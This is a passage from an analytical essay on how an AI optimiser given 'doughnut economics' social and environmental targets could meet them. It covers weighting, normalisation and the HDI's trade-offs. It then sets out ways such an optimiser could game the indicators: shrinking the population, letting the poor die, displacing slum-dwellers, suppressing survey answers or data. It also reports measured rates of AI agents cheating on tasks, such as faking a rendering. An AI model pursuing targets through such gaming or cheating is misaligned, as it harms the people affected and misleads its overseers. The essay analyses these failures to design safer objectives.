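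Suppose the pressure from each unit of consumption is uncertain in the example with the old technology. The best estimate is still 2, and the possible values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The permitted level of consumption then depends on how high a chance of breaking the limit people are willing to accept.

| Accepted chance of a breach | Consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
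| 50% | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| 5% | 4.29 | 4.14 |
| 1% | 4.06 | 4.03 |
| 0.1% | 3.82 | 3.91 |

Cutting the risk from 5 to 1 per cent lowers welfare by about 0.03 for each percentage point. Cutting it from 1 to 0.1 per cent lowers welfare by about 0.13 for each point, more than four times as much. Anyone who chooses 1 per cent over 0.1 has therefore implicitly put a value on safety. They cannot avoid this by demanding zero risk, because on this bell curve every level of consumption carries some chance of a breach.

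A probability limit also leaves out how bad the breach would be. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of pushing pressure to 10.1 and a plan with a 1 per cent chance of pushing it to 100 would both be acceptable. Distinguishing them requires either a second limit for severe breaches, with its own probability, or a weight for severity.

### Compromises that weights miss

Limits don't remove the need for value judgments, but they can lead to some solutions that weights can't. Imagine a region that can build a large dam, a small dam or no dam on its only river. A dam provides electricity but damages the river.

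| Plan | Shortfall | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 10% | 90% |
| Small dam | 55% | 55% |
| No dam | 90% | 10% |

The small dam is a reasonable compromise, and no other plan is better on both measures. Yet no pair of positive weights would select it. The large dam and no dam average 50 per cent on each measure, so whatever the weights, their average total is lower, and so better, than the small dam's. At least one of the two must therefore score better than the small dam. A limit of 60 per cent on overshoot would rule out the large dam and leave the small one as the best choice for people.

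Economists and engineers call a set of possibilities like this non-convex. In a convex problem, some plan always matches or beats the halfway point between the results of any two plans. If the region had many similar rivers, it could put large dams on half of them and leave the rest alone, which would beat building small dams everywhere. With one river, it can't mix the plans. The compromise, a small dam, falls short of the halfway point between a large dam and no dam, so no choice of weights gives it the highest score.

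The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that weighted sums tend to produce extreme solutions, and produce only those when the curve of possibilities is fully concave. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which every weight below 1 gives an answer that ignores the limit, while every weight above 1 pushes the restricted quantity to zero and greatly worsens the objective. Even the adjustable weight settles on the right answer in this example only if a damping term stops it swinging between the two extremes.

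Such dents are common in engineering. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which is about software that decides where to put material in a structure, notes that many applications are not convex, so no combination of weights can find some of the best compromises. Dents are probably common in environmental policy too, since power grids, railways and sewers are often useless when half built.

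Scoring options by their worst weighted result, instead of the sum of their results, can select these compromises. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) ranks routes this way. With equal weights, the worst result is 90 for the large dam, 90 for no dam and 55 for the small dam, so the small dam ranks first. The method still requires weights, because somebody has to decide that a 55 per cent shortfall is as bad as a 55 per cent overshoot. It also concentrates all effort on the worst problem, which in the doughnut would be chemical pollution.

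### How units become weights

Comparing different things in percentages isn't neutral, because the answer depends on what the percentages are taken of. In the consumption example, the switch from 5 units to 6 came when the weight on shortfall was 1.2 times the weight on overshoot. If the planner had measured shortfall in units of consumption and overshoot in units of pressure, the switch would have come at 2 times. A planner who gives shortfall 1.5 times as much weight as overshoot would therefore choose 6 units when working in percentages and 5 when working in plain units.

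The effect is much larger in the doughnut. Fanning and Raworth publish their indicators without adding them up, but an agent told to minimise total overshoot would have to add them. On their scale, 100 points of overshoot equal 70 parts per million of carbon dioxide or 60 million tonnes of hazardous chemicals a year. That tonnage is only 3 per cent of the 1,964 million tonnes of these chemicals that the world produced in 2021–2022.

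| Achievement | Overshoot removed |
|---|---|
| Cut production of hazardous chemicals by 3%, to 1,904 million tonnes | 100 points |
| Return carbon dioxide from 416 to 350 parts per million | 94 points |

An agent adding up percentages would value a 3 per cent cut in chemical production more than returning atmospheric carbon dioxide to its 1988 level of 350 parts per million. In its total, cutting chemical production by 0.1 per cent would offset a year's rise in carbon dioxide, about 2.2 parts per million. No toxicologist or climate scientist proposed that trade-off. A score based on the percentage cut from today's level would reverse the ranking, because returning to 350 parts per million is a 16 per cent cut.

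In a normalised score, the boundary marks the safe level and also sets the weight on every tonne above it. If Fanning and Raworth had set the limit for hazardous chemicals twice as high, overshoot would be about 1,540 per cent instead of 3,174, and each tonne would count half as much.

Shortfall and overshoot also have different ranges. A social shortfall can't exceed 100 per cent, which would mean everyone goes without, but overshoot has no maximum. The shortfalls on all 21 social indicators add up to 782 points, while the overshoot for chemical pollution alone is 3,174 points. In a simple total, cutting hazardous chemicals by 24 per cent would count as much as ending every social shortfall, including hunger, illiteracy, corruption and dictatorship.

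An agent could cap each indicator at 100 points, but then only carbon dioxide, at 94, would still respond to small changes among the three largest environmental worries named so far. The chemical indicator would stay at its cap even if production halved, and so would the extinction rate, whose overshoot is 900 per cent, even after a large fall. Equal weights per indicator would also give climate twice the weight of chemical pollution, because the doughnut has two indicators for climate and one for chemical pollution.

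### Indices that combine people and planet

Some organisations combine people and nature on purpose and publish the formula. UNDP starts with the Human Development Index (HDI):

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Each part of the Human Development Index is a score between 0 and 1. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the health score at 0 for a life expectancy of 20 years and at 1 for 85 years. The income score rises from 0 at $100 a year per person to 1 at $75,000, on a logarithmic scale, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

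In the planetary pressures-adjusted index, on which Iceland falls 40 places, the adjustment factor is the average of two scores based on annual tonnes per person:

carbon score = (76.61 − carbon dioxide) / 76.61

materials score = (90.27 − material footprint) / 90.27

Both maximums are records that Qatar set, for carbon dioxide in 1997 and for materials in 2014. UNDP acknowledges that country rankings are sensitive to these choices. China, with 8.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 24.9 tonnes of materials, has a factor of 0.808, which lowers its HDI from 0.797 to an adjusted 0.644.

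Most countries' emissions look small when measured against Qatar's record. China's emissions of 8.3 tonnes take only 5 per cent off its score, although they are about five times the equal share of 1.61 tonnes in the 2018 comparison of countries.

The India Forum's *Problem with the Planetary-Pressures Adjusted HDI* (2025) objects that the Nordic countries stay near the top of the adjusted ranking despite using huge amounts of resources. UNDP's 2023 figures only partly support this, since Denmark drops just six places but Norway drops 49.

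The Happy Planet Index divides instead of multiplying. In simple terms, it is the number of years people live, times how satisfied they are with their lives, divided by their ecological footprint. The footprint is the area of productive land and water needed to supply what a person uses and absorb the waste. The full formula in Hot or Cool Institute's *The 2026 Happy Planet Index Methodology Paper* (2026) is

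HPI = 0.09 × (life expectancy × (satisfaction + 3.99) − 77.25) × (1.48 + 7.03) / (footprint + 7.03)

Satisfaction is how people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, and 1.48 is a fair footprint per person in 2025, measured in hectares of average productivity. A country scores 100 if its people live to 85, rate their lives at 10 and keep to the fair footprint.

Halving a footprint from 3 hectares to 1.5 would double the score under simple division, but adding 7.03 to both figures reduces the gain to 18 per cent. The Hot or Cool Institute chose 7.03 so that the final score would be equally sensitive to people's lives and to their footprints, given how much each varies between countries. This is a sensible way to stop either part from dominating the ranking, but it makes the value of nature depend on statistics about countries. If the world's footprints became more alike while the average stayed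 the same, the same method would produce a smaller number, and a hectare would count for more even though land was no scarcer.

Hot or Cool also applies a fixed limit. It leaves out countries involved in a conflict that killed more than 1 in 1,000 people in a year, including the country mainly responsible for the deaths, so neither Russia nor Ukraine has had a score since 2022. It says it excludes them because wartime statistics are unreliable and the footprint misses much of the environmental damage from war. It calls the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary".

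### What a year of life is worth

The economist Martin Ravallion, who directed research at the World Bank, made the best-known criticism of such formulas, focusing on the HDI. Until 2010, UNDP calculated the HDI by averaging its three parts, so a country could fully make up for poor health with a high income score. UNDP then switched to multiplying the parts to make this harder. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that the change had greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones.

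*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates how much extra income would keep a country's HDI the same if people lived a year less. The amount is $0.51 a year per person for Zimbabwe, $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income per person by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised its HDI. The value of a year of life implied by the HDI was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher.

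Multiplication produces this result because Zimbabwe's income was close to the bottom of the scale. If a country's income score is nearly zero, a few cents can increase it by a large percentage, and in a product a percentage rise in one part cancels an equal percentage fall in another. On the scale UNDP uses now, the value of a year of life works out as

income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20)

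For Benin, where income is $3,806 and life expectancy is 60.8 years, this comes to about $340. In the nine countries with incomes above $75,000, further income adds nothing to the index, so no increase in income would make up for a lost year of life expectancy.

The same reasoning gives the adjusted index an implied carbon price. If Benin's adjustment factor is close to 1, about $270 of extra income per person would cancel the effect of one more tonne of carbon dioxide per person on the index. In a country with an income of $70,000 and a factor of 0.75, it would take about $12,000. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Some people might still want rich countries to face a higher price, but UNDP gives no argument for one 44 times as high.

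Francisco Rodríguez defended the HDI for UNDP. According to Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Rodríguez argued that trade-offs were not relevant to the index and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion replied that UNDP had abandoned the old formula precisely because it disliked that formula's trade-offs. Ravallion preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which generalises the old HDI and also makes it harder to offset one part with another. Rodríguez and two colleagues published a fuller defence in 2011, and Ravallion answered that too.

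A later paper, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. It traces both problems to particular mathematical assumptions and shows how to build an index without them.

Ravallion has the stronger argument on whether trade-offs exist, since any formula that combines several things into one number has them. Rodríguez's position is more reasonable if the HDI is used only as a measure. A strange exchange rate does little harm in a ranking of countries, because no minister would shorten lives by a year to gain 52 cents. If an optimiser were given the index as its objective, the exchange rates would determine what it did, and the ranking would hardly matter.

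UNDP's latest report, published on 1 December 2026, scores human development and nature separately. It introduces a Nature Relationship Index, which assesses whether nature is accessible, respected and protected in 152 countries. UNDP wants governments to use it alongside the HDI, according to ABC Color's *El desarrollo humano mundial no alcanzará un nivel 'muy alto' hasta 2060* (2026). The two indices seem to measure different things. NDTV Profit's *Human Development Stalls At Historic Low As Poorest Nations Fall Further Behind* (2026) reports that countries at the lower end of the HDI average 0.62 on the new index and those at the higher end 0.61.

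If the two numbers are kept separate, a government that raises one and lowers the other has to defend that decision in public. An optimiser given both as objectives would need a rule for such cases before it started, and any rule that let a gain in one make up for a loss in the other would contain a trade-off weight.

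## How could an optimiser meet the targets at people's expense?

Even if everyone agreed on the trade-off weights, an optimiser could improve its score without helping anyone, because the doughnut's indicators leave out things that human readers take for granted. A minister who learns that a smaller share of people are hungry assumes that some hungry people got food, but the indicator doesn't require an optimiser to lower the share that way.

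No AI system has had the chance to try the strategies below on a real population. They are inferences from how the indicators work, although some of the same patterns have appeared in national statistics and in tests of AI agents.

### Fewer people

Suppose eight people live on a planet that can bear 40 units of pressure a year, and meeting one person's basic needs causes 6 units. Meeting everyone's needs would cause 48 units, so no plan can keep all eight people above the minimum and total pressure within the limit. With six people, the total would be only 36 units. An agent that is given both targets and can influence the population therefore has a reason to reduce it to six.

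Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett (2021), in *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*, made a similar calculation for the real world. By the estimate they use, humanity's demands on nature in 2019 were about 1.7 times what nature could regenerate. They assumed that a sustainable economy would have a third less natural and produced capital combined, and calculated that it could provide 3.3 billion people, or 42 per cent of the population at the time, with $20,000 a year at 2011 prices. The rounded figures they print give closer to 3.1 billion. A population of 9 billion could have about $11,840 each, compared with an average of about $16,000 in 2019.

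The three economists stress that these estimates are crude. The estimates also hold technology constant, and $20,000 buys far more than a basic minimum. The economists mention women's education, family planning and reproductive health as ways to lower future population. But an optimiser given only their formula would have no reason to choose these measures over famine.

Dasgupta and colleagues' data could also lead an optimiser to favour a small, rich population over a large one with modest incomes. Across 136 countries, the ecological footprint per person rises roughly with income to the power of 0.41, so doubling income goes with a footprint only a third larger. On that curve, if half as many people had the same total income, their combined footprint would be a third smaller. Sharing a fixed total income more equally would make the combined footprint larger, which Dasgupta and colleagues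 call depressing. However, the curve compares different countries, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the world's population or distribution of income changed.

Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has several rules for choosing a population. Suppose people share the 40 units equally, and a person's wellbeing is the square root of the units they have. One person alone has a wellbeing of 6.3, while six people have 2.6 each, or 15.5 in total. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, so the one person comes out ahead. Total utilitarianism ranks them by total wellbeing, so the six do. Without the minimum of 6 units, 40 people with one unit each would rank even higher under total utilitarianism, with a total of 40.

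Partha Dasgupta notes in *Birth and Death* that this preference for large populations with low living standards has long been known and was later named the "Repugnant Conclusion". His own theory lets people give less weight to children they could have than to themselves and the children they already have. According to *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, a review of his book, the theory recommends fewer people with more consumption each than total utilitarianism does.

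The doughnut doesn't settle this debate, since one person with 40 units and six people with 6.7 each would both satisfy it. Work in the field often leaves out population size. Dasgupta (2018), in *Global Population Size and the United Nations’ Sustainable Development Goals*, described it as "conspicuous by its absence" from ecological economics.

Requiring that all eight people stay would force the agent to cut the pressure of meeting each person's needs from 6 units to 5, which is presumably what the goal was meant to achieve. But a fixed number would also give the agent a reason to stop people from choosing to have fewer children. It would be better to calculate the total pressure of every plan from an agreed population forecast, regardless of how many people are actually alive. This removes the reward for having fewer people, but doesn't protect any particular person.

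### Deaths that improve the figures

In a community of 100 people, 35 don't have enough food. If 10 of them die, 25 of the remaining 90 people, or 28 per cent, are short of food. The shortfall has fallen by 7 percentage points even though nobody has more to eat.

Measured poverty falls when a poor person dies, which Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, call a "glaring paradox" in all the commonly used measures of poverty. The doughnut has the same problem because most of its social indicators are percentages of living people. Its health indicators cover deaths of children under five and access to health services, but none of its 21 indicators with data measures how long adults live.

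Something close to the paradox happened in Botswana. *Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) reports that the share of people there in extreme poverty fell from 33.6 per cent in 1990 to 29.5 per cent in 2000. Over the same decade, the HIV epidemic helped cut life expectancy from 63.6 years to 45.6. A poverty rate can therefore improve during a catastrophe, though these figures don't show that the deaths caused the fall in poverty.

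Kanbur and Mukherjee fix this by continuing to count people after they die, until the age they should have reached, perhaps 80. In the simplest version, a poor person who lives to 40 counts twice, once for herself and once for someone who would otherwise still be alive. If the 35 hungry people in the community live to 40 and the other 65 live to 80, the corrected share of hungry people is 70 out of 135, or 52 per cent, so shorter lives among the hungry now raise the figure. However, the method requires assuming an income for each dead person, and Kanbur and Mukherjee acknowledge that lowering the target age from 80 to 70 may change which population looks poorer.

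Averaging the poverty rate with a death rate seems simpler, but it can go wrong. Baland and colleagues imagine a society with two newborns, who are never poor, and two one-year-olds, who are either poor or dead:

| The two one-year-olds | Poor, as a share of the living | Dead, as a share of all four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poor | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| One poor, one dead | 33% | 25% | 29% |
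| Both dead | 0% | 50% | 25% |

An optimiser scored on this average would avoid causing one death but would have no reason to avoid causing two. The problem comes from dividing the two figures by different populations. The Human Poverty Index, an established measure of this kind, has the same flaw.

Baland and colleagues divide both by the same population:

total deprivation = (*p* + *γ* · *d*) / (*f* + *p* + *d*)

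Here *p* is the number of people living in poverty, *f* the number living free of it, and *d* the number who died too young and would otherwise still be counted. The weight *γ* is how bad a year lost to early death is compared with a year in poverty. On this measure, the poor countries in the study look considerably worse off. In 2015, people there spent 703 million years in poverty and lost another 402 million to early death. Total deprivation and income poverty moved in opposite directions in about 8 per cent of the comparisons over time.

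They set *γ* cautiously at 1, which is reasonable for a statistic. In the community of 100, total deprivation would then be 35 per cent both before and after the ten deaths, so an optimiser would be indifferent between a poor person living and dying. Somebody would have to choose a higher *γ* to give the optimiser a reason to keep people alive. With a *γ* of 2, for example, the deaths would raise deprivation to 45 per cent.

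Baland and colleagues also count a death as premature only if it comes before the age of 50, so the death of a poor 60-year-old would still improve the score. Raising the age to 80 or 90 would fix most of this problem. Having fewer babies would also improve the score, since young children are more likely to die than older ones.

An optimiser could also shrink the group that an indicator covers by displacing people instead of killing them. The doughnut's housing indicator is the share of city-dwellers who live in slums, now 32 per cent. If an optimiser drove 12 slum-dwellers into the countryside from a city of 100 people with 32 in slums, 20 of the remaining 88 would live in slums, or 23 per cent.

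### Helping the people nearest the line

It costs less to lift someone over a poverty line from just below it than from far below. If the line is $15 a day, an extra $10 a day would lift ten people who live on $14, or one person who lives on $5. An agent that counts how many people cross the line would choose the ten. Many people would agree, but the agent would make the same choice every year as long as people remained just below the line.

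The agent could do still better by taking money from the poorest. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1976 that making poor people poorer doesn't change the number of poor people. This led economists to measures that depend on how far each person is below the line. One of the best known takes each person's gap as a fraction of the line, squares it, and averages the result over the population. Three people below the $15 line show how it works:

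| | Daily incomes | Share below the line | Squared-gap measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5, $14, $14 | 100% | 0.151 |
| The poorest gives $1 to each of the others | $3, $15, $15 | 33% | 0.213 |
| The poorest dies instead | $14, $14 | 100% | 0.004 |

Squaring the gaps removes the reward for robbing the poorest person, but that person's death now greatly improves the score. An agent with this score would have a stronger reason to let the poorest die than one that only counted the people in poverty. Squaring the gaps therefore has to be combined with keeping the dead in the count and giving a lost year of life at least as much weight as a year in the deepest poverty.

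### Whole countries at a cut-off

As with homicide, everyone in a country counts as falling short on child deaths if more than 25 of every 1,000 children there die before the age of five. Fanning and Raworth estimate that 42 per cent of the world's people fell short on this measure in 2021–2022, down from 75 per cent in 2000–2001.

Imagine two countries, each with 100 million people and 2 million births a year. One loses 26 children per 1,000 and the other loses 100. Cutting the first country's rate to 25 would save 2,000 children a year and move 100 million people out of shortfall. Halving the second country's rate would save 100,000 children a year but leave its whole population in shortfall. In a third country of the same size, the rate could rise from 10 to 25, and 30,000 more children would die each year without any change in the indicator.

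In the real data, one country largely determines the richest group's homicide figure. About 32 per cent of people in this group live in countries with at least 5 homicides per 100,000 people. Of the group's 35 countries with data, only the United States and the Bahamas have rates that high. If the American rate fell just below 5, the group's figure would drop to almost zero, although most of the killings would continue.

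The measure of child deaths is simple to fix by counting individual children. An agent rewarded for each death prevented would work in the second country as well as the first. The reward would still need a rule about births, because an agent could also prevent child deaths by preventing births. The autocracy measure is harder to fix because it classifies whole countries. It treats everyone in a country as having the same political voice, so an agent would gain nothing from a reform that gave people more say but left the regime in the same category.

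### Changing answers instead of conditions

Some indicators are based on survey answers. One measures whether people see widespread corruption, and in another, 24 per cent of people say they have nobody to count on in times of trouble.

An agent could lower the share of people who see widespread corruption by making officials more honest, by closing the newspapers that report corruption, or by persuading people that officials are honest. An effective campaign against corruption might raise the share for a while, because trials would keep the subject in the news. The share has fallen by 5 percentage points since 2005, but that figure alone can't show whether officials became more honest or people became less well informed.

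Surveys can instead ask about experience, such as whether an official demanded a bribe in the past year. Propaganda has less influence on these answers, but frightened people may not answer truthfully, and most people never see the largest bribes. Independent audits would help as long as the agent had no influence over the auditors.

An optimiser could also improve a figure by losing data. The typical social indicator covers 151 countries with about 90 per cent of the world's people. Suppose ten countries with equal populations report, nine with a shortfall of 30 per cent and one with a shortfall of 80 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but it drops to 30 per cent if the worst-off country stops collecting data. Giving every missing country the worst possible score would prevent this, but it would also penalise countries that can't afford surveys.

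### When an objective leaves something out

These repairs add missing concerns one at a time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the general case in which an objective includes only some of the things people value. In their model, resources are limited, so getting more of one thing eventually means having less of another.

If something the objective omits is still above its lowest possible level, the agent can raise its score by shifting a little of those resources to something the objective counts. So if the agent settles on a final state, everything omitted must be at its minimum. That minimum might be tolerable. For example, an agent that used up all the leftover paint in the world would do little harm.

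Their main theorem gives the exact conditions for serious harm. Moving the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one thing the objective omits must be able to fall low enough. Pursuing any incomplete objective then eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. The first condition can hold if, as people get more of each good, additional amounts matter less to them relative to the resources needed to provide them.

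Their own example is a video site whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and limits on people's attention mean that the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The agent's objective includes only revenue and engagement. If these start at 1 each, and variety and wellbeing start at 7 each, the agent could take the following path:

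| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and wellbeing, each | Agent's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent's score keeps rising, while total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. A weak or briefly used optimiser might therefore only do good, so early success with a target is poor evidence that optimising harder for it is safe.

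The theorem doesn't fit the doughnut perfectly, because it assumes that the agent always wants more of whatever its objective includes, whereas progress in the doughnut stops counting once the world reaches a line. But the world is far from most of those lines, and until it reaches them, an agent could gain by taking resources from things the doughnut doesn't measure, such as racial equality, for which there is no data, or cultural rights, which Fanning and Raworth may add later.

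The first of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the agent to leave everything its objective doesn't mention unchanged. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, provided the score values the listed things correctly. But they concede that it is hard to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is for people to check on the agent regularly and change its objective or switch it off. This is guaranteed to help only if the agent doesn't waste resources, its objective lists the things that matter most at the time, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without these restrictions, the safest choice in the paper's model is to switch the agent off at once. The doughnut has had three versions in thirteen years, so a fast agent could do a lot of damage between revisions.

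Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome in their model, even if the objective lists only two things at each step, the one where extra resources would benefit people most and the one where they would benefit people least. Identifying those two things would require knowing how much people currently value everything, which the doughnut's indicators don't measure.

Later theoretical work gives less reason to hope that the objective can be fixed. If the conditions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* hold, even a much longer list of indicators would not make a very capable agent safe.

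### How often current agents cheat

Current AI agents exploit gaps between a score and the task it represents, some far more often than others. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published a tracker of how often agents do this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

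The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 again did very well, but its cheating rate was 11 per cent. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Grok's was 78 per cent. One of the Center's researchers recalls that agents on an earlier test of freelance work used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. He says plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

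Gray Swan attributes much of the cheating by AI models to training that rewards them for passing a check, whether or not they have done the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that even low rates of cheating add up, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent with 1,000 chances would cheat about eight times.

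These tests are direct evidence that agents game their tasks, but not that an agent would let poor people die to improve a statistic. Experiments in which learning agents manage a simulated Earth are closer to that case. The low rates of gaming in these tests are still encouraging, because a model that ignores an easy loophole seems to be following what its users meant. But in a typical test, everyone can agree on what counts as cheating. It is less clear whether an agent is cheating when it spends its budget on people just below the poverty line, since the target as written rewards that.

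### Would rights and consent close the gaps?

One natural reply is that nobody would give an AI the doughnut alone, and that its goal would also include human rights, a requirement for consent and a protected population. These additions would help a lot, because a ban on killing and coercion would rule out the most frightening plans, including massacres, forced sterilisation and the eviction of slum-dwellers.

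A ban on killing doesn't stop an agent from neglecting people who will die without help. Preventing that requires a duty to save lives and a decision about how many resources the agent should devote to it. The ban also needs a rule about risk, because an agent that could never put anyone at risk could do almost nothing. Almost any large policy changes who dies. For example, new roads lead to some fatal crashes, and closing a coal plant may leave some people cold.

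Requiring consent is good protection for people who are already alive, but it gives little guidance on how many people there should be. Potential people may never exist, so they can't be parties to a contract, as Dasgupta (1997) points out in *Population, consumption and resources*. If everyone alive freely chose to have no children, humanity would die out without any breach of consent. An agent could also keep persuading people until they agreed, as in Russell's story of a machine that persuades them to have fewer children. A rule against manipulation would help, but it would need a test to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

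Protecting the population has the clearest benefit. If eight people need 6 units each and the limit is 40, the agent can no longer succeed by losing two people. It has to find a cleaner way to meet their needs or report that it can't satisfy the goal. People could then decide whether to relax the limit for a time, lower the minimum or wait for better technology.

Requiring an agent to respect rights and consent protects people least when the targets are thresholds. To get one more country past a child mortality threshold, an agent could spend its entire health budget where 26 children in 1,000 die and nothing where 100 do. It would have killed or forced nobody, and everyone it treated might have gladly agreed.

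## What happened when learning agents were given these targets?

Several research groups have given artificial agents an environmental limit and a social minimum to respect, always in simulated worlds described by a few equations. Most of these agents used reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. Its only information about climate or poverty comes from the simulation and the reward. The researchers therefore had to turn "stay within the limits" into a number, and their choice of reward could change what happened to the simulated world, even when the limits were the same.

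### Welfare, safety and sustainability in a two-state world

The smallest of these worlds can be solved on paper, without a learning agent. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) describes an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, an agent can put low or high pressure on it. Low pressure does no harm and gives a reward of, say, 0.5. High pressure gives a reward of 1 but may cause a collapse. A degraded environment gives no reward until it recovers, which it can do only under low pressure.

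They compared a cautious policy, which always uses low pressure, with a risky one, which uses high pressure until the environment collapses and then low pressure until it recovers.

Let *δ* be the chance that high pressure causes a collapse at any step, and *ρ* the chance that a degraded environment recovers. The discount factor *γ* is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A policy's value is its average reward per step, with later steps counting for less. The cautious policy earns 0.5 at every step, so its value is 0.5. Starting from prosperity, the value of the risky policy is

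(1 − *δ*)(1 − *γ*(1 − *ρ*)) / (1 − *γ*(1 − *δ* − *ρ*))

With a recovery chance of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the better policy changes from risky to cautious when the chance of collapse rises above about 0.19. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.28 / 0.37, or 0.68, for a collapse chance of 0.1, and 0.7 × 0.28 / 0.55, or 0.36, for a collapse chance of 0.3.

| Policy | Value when prosperous | Value when degraded | Share of time degraded in the long run |
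|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0% |
| Risky, collapse chance 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 33% |
| Risky, collapse chance 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 60% |

Barfuss and colleagues compare three aims: maximising welfare, safety and sustainability. An agent that maximises welfare picks the policy with the higher value. A policy is safe if the environment ends up and stays prosperous, which only the cautious policy achieves. A policy is sustainable if every state it keeps returning to has a value of at least a chosen minimum.

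With a minimum of 0.3 and a collapse chance of 0.1, the risky policy counts as sustainable, because even the degraded state has a value of 0.44. All of that value comes from rewards the agent expects after the recovery. The agent gets nothing on the step when the environment collapses or during the recovery, which takes five steps on average. If each step were a year and the rewards were food, people would go hungry for about six years in every fifteen while the policy still met the minimum. A minimum on each year's reward would rule this out. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles "weak sustainability", which lets a gain in one thing make up for a loss in another.

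A policy that is both safe and sustainable exists whenever the reward for low pressure is at least as high as the minimum. If low pressure earns 0.5, such a policy exists for a minimum of 0.3 but not for one of 0.7. This is a small version of the question of whether everyone's needs fit within the limits. The choice of objective can't change whether such a policy exists.

The researchers then varied the two probabilities, the discount factor, the low reward and the minimum, each between 0 and 1. In about 45 per cent of cases, the policy met either all three aims or none of them. The most common mixed result was a risky policy that maximised welfare but was neither sustainable nor safe. About a quarter of cases were both safe and sustainable, but this follows from the set-up, because half of the policies were cautious and the low reward exceeds the minimum in half of all random draws. These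 shares come from imaginary worlds and do not estimate how likely each outcome is in the real world.

Impatience makes the conflict worse. With a discount factor of 0.5, the risky policy has a value of 0.56 even when the chance of collapse is 0.3, which beats the cautious policy's steady 0.5. But an agent with unlimited patience can still prefer the risky policy. If all future steps count equally and the chance of collapse is 0.1, the risky policy earns the high reward on 60 per cent of steps and nothing on the rest, so its value is 0.60, still higher than the cautious policy's.

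For the climate, Barfuss and colleagues assume that recovery would take so long that its yearly chance is close to zero. They conclude that all three aims favour caution if a collapse would typically take about 20 years or less under high pressure. If it would take 50 years or more, maximising welfare probably favours the risky policy. This matches the formula, which, with no recovery and a discount factor of 0.97 a year, gives the risky policy a value of 0.38 if the collapse takes 20 years on average and 0.60 if it takes 50. A welfare-maximiser would therefore accept permanent ruin if it came late enough. The researchers call treating the climate as a single switch a huge simplification and offer the comparison as an illustration.

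### Carbon, output and knowledge

Most of the learning experiments use a slightly richer world called AYS, which Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, built from three quantities. *A* is the carbon in the air above the pre-industrial stock of about 600 billion tonnes. *Y* is the world's yearly economic output. *S* is people's knowledge of renewable energy, which grows as they produce more of it. Each year the three change as follows:

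- carbon: emissions − *A* / 50
- output: (3% − 0.00857% × *A*) × *Y*
- knowledge: renewable energy produced − *S* / 50

Carbon slows economic growth, which stops when *A* reaches 350 billion tonnes. Producing goods takes energy, and the share that comes from renewables rises with people's knowledge of them.

The simulations start from conditions close to those of about 2015, with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon, economic output of $70 trillion and little knowledge of renewables. The model's equations imply that fossil fuels at this point supply 98 per cent of the energy and emit about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Nature absorbs 4.8 billion, so the excess grows by about 5 billion tonnes a year.

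Kittel and colleagues required excess carbon to stay below 345 billion tonnes, which the world would reach in about 20 years at the starting rate. They also required economic output to stay above $40 trillion, their figure for the year 2000. The carbon limit is lenient, because it corresponds to a carbon dioxide concentration of 450 parts per million, the top of the zone of uncertainty. The planetary boundary of 350 would allow only about 135 billion tonnes of excess carbon, so every simulation would start in breach of it.

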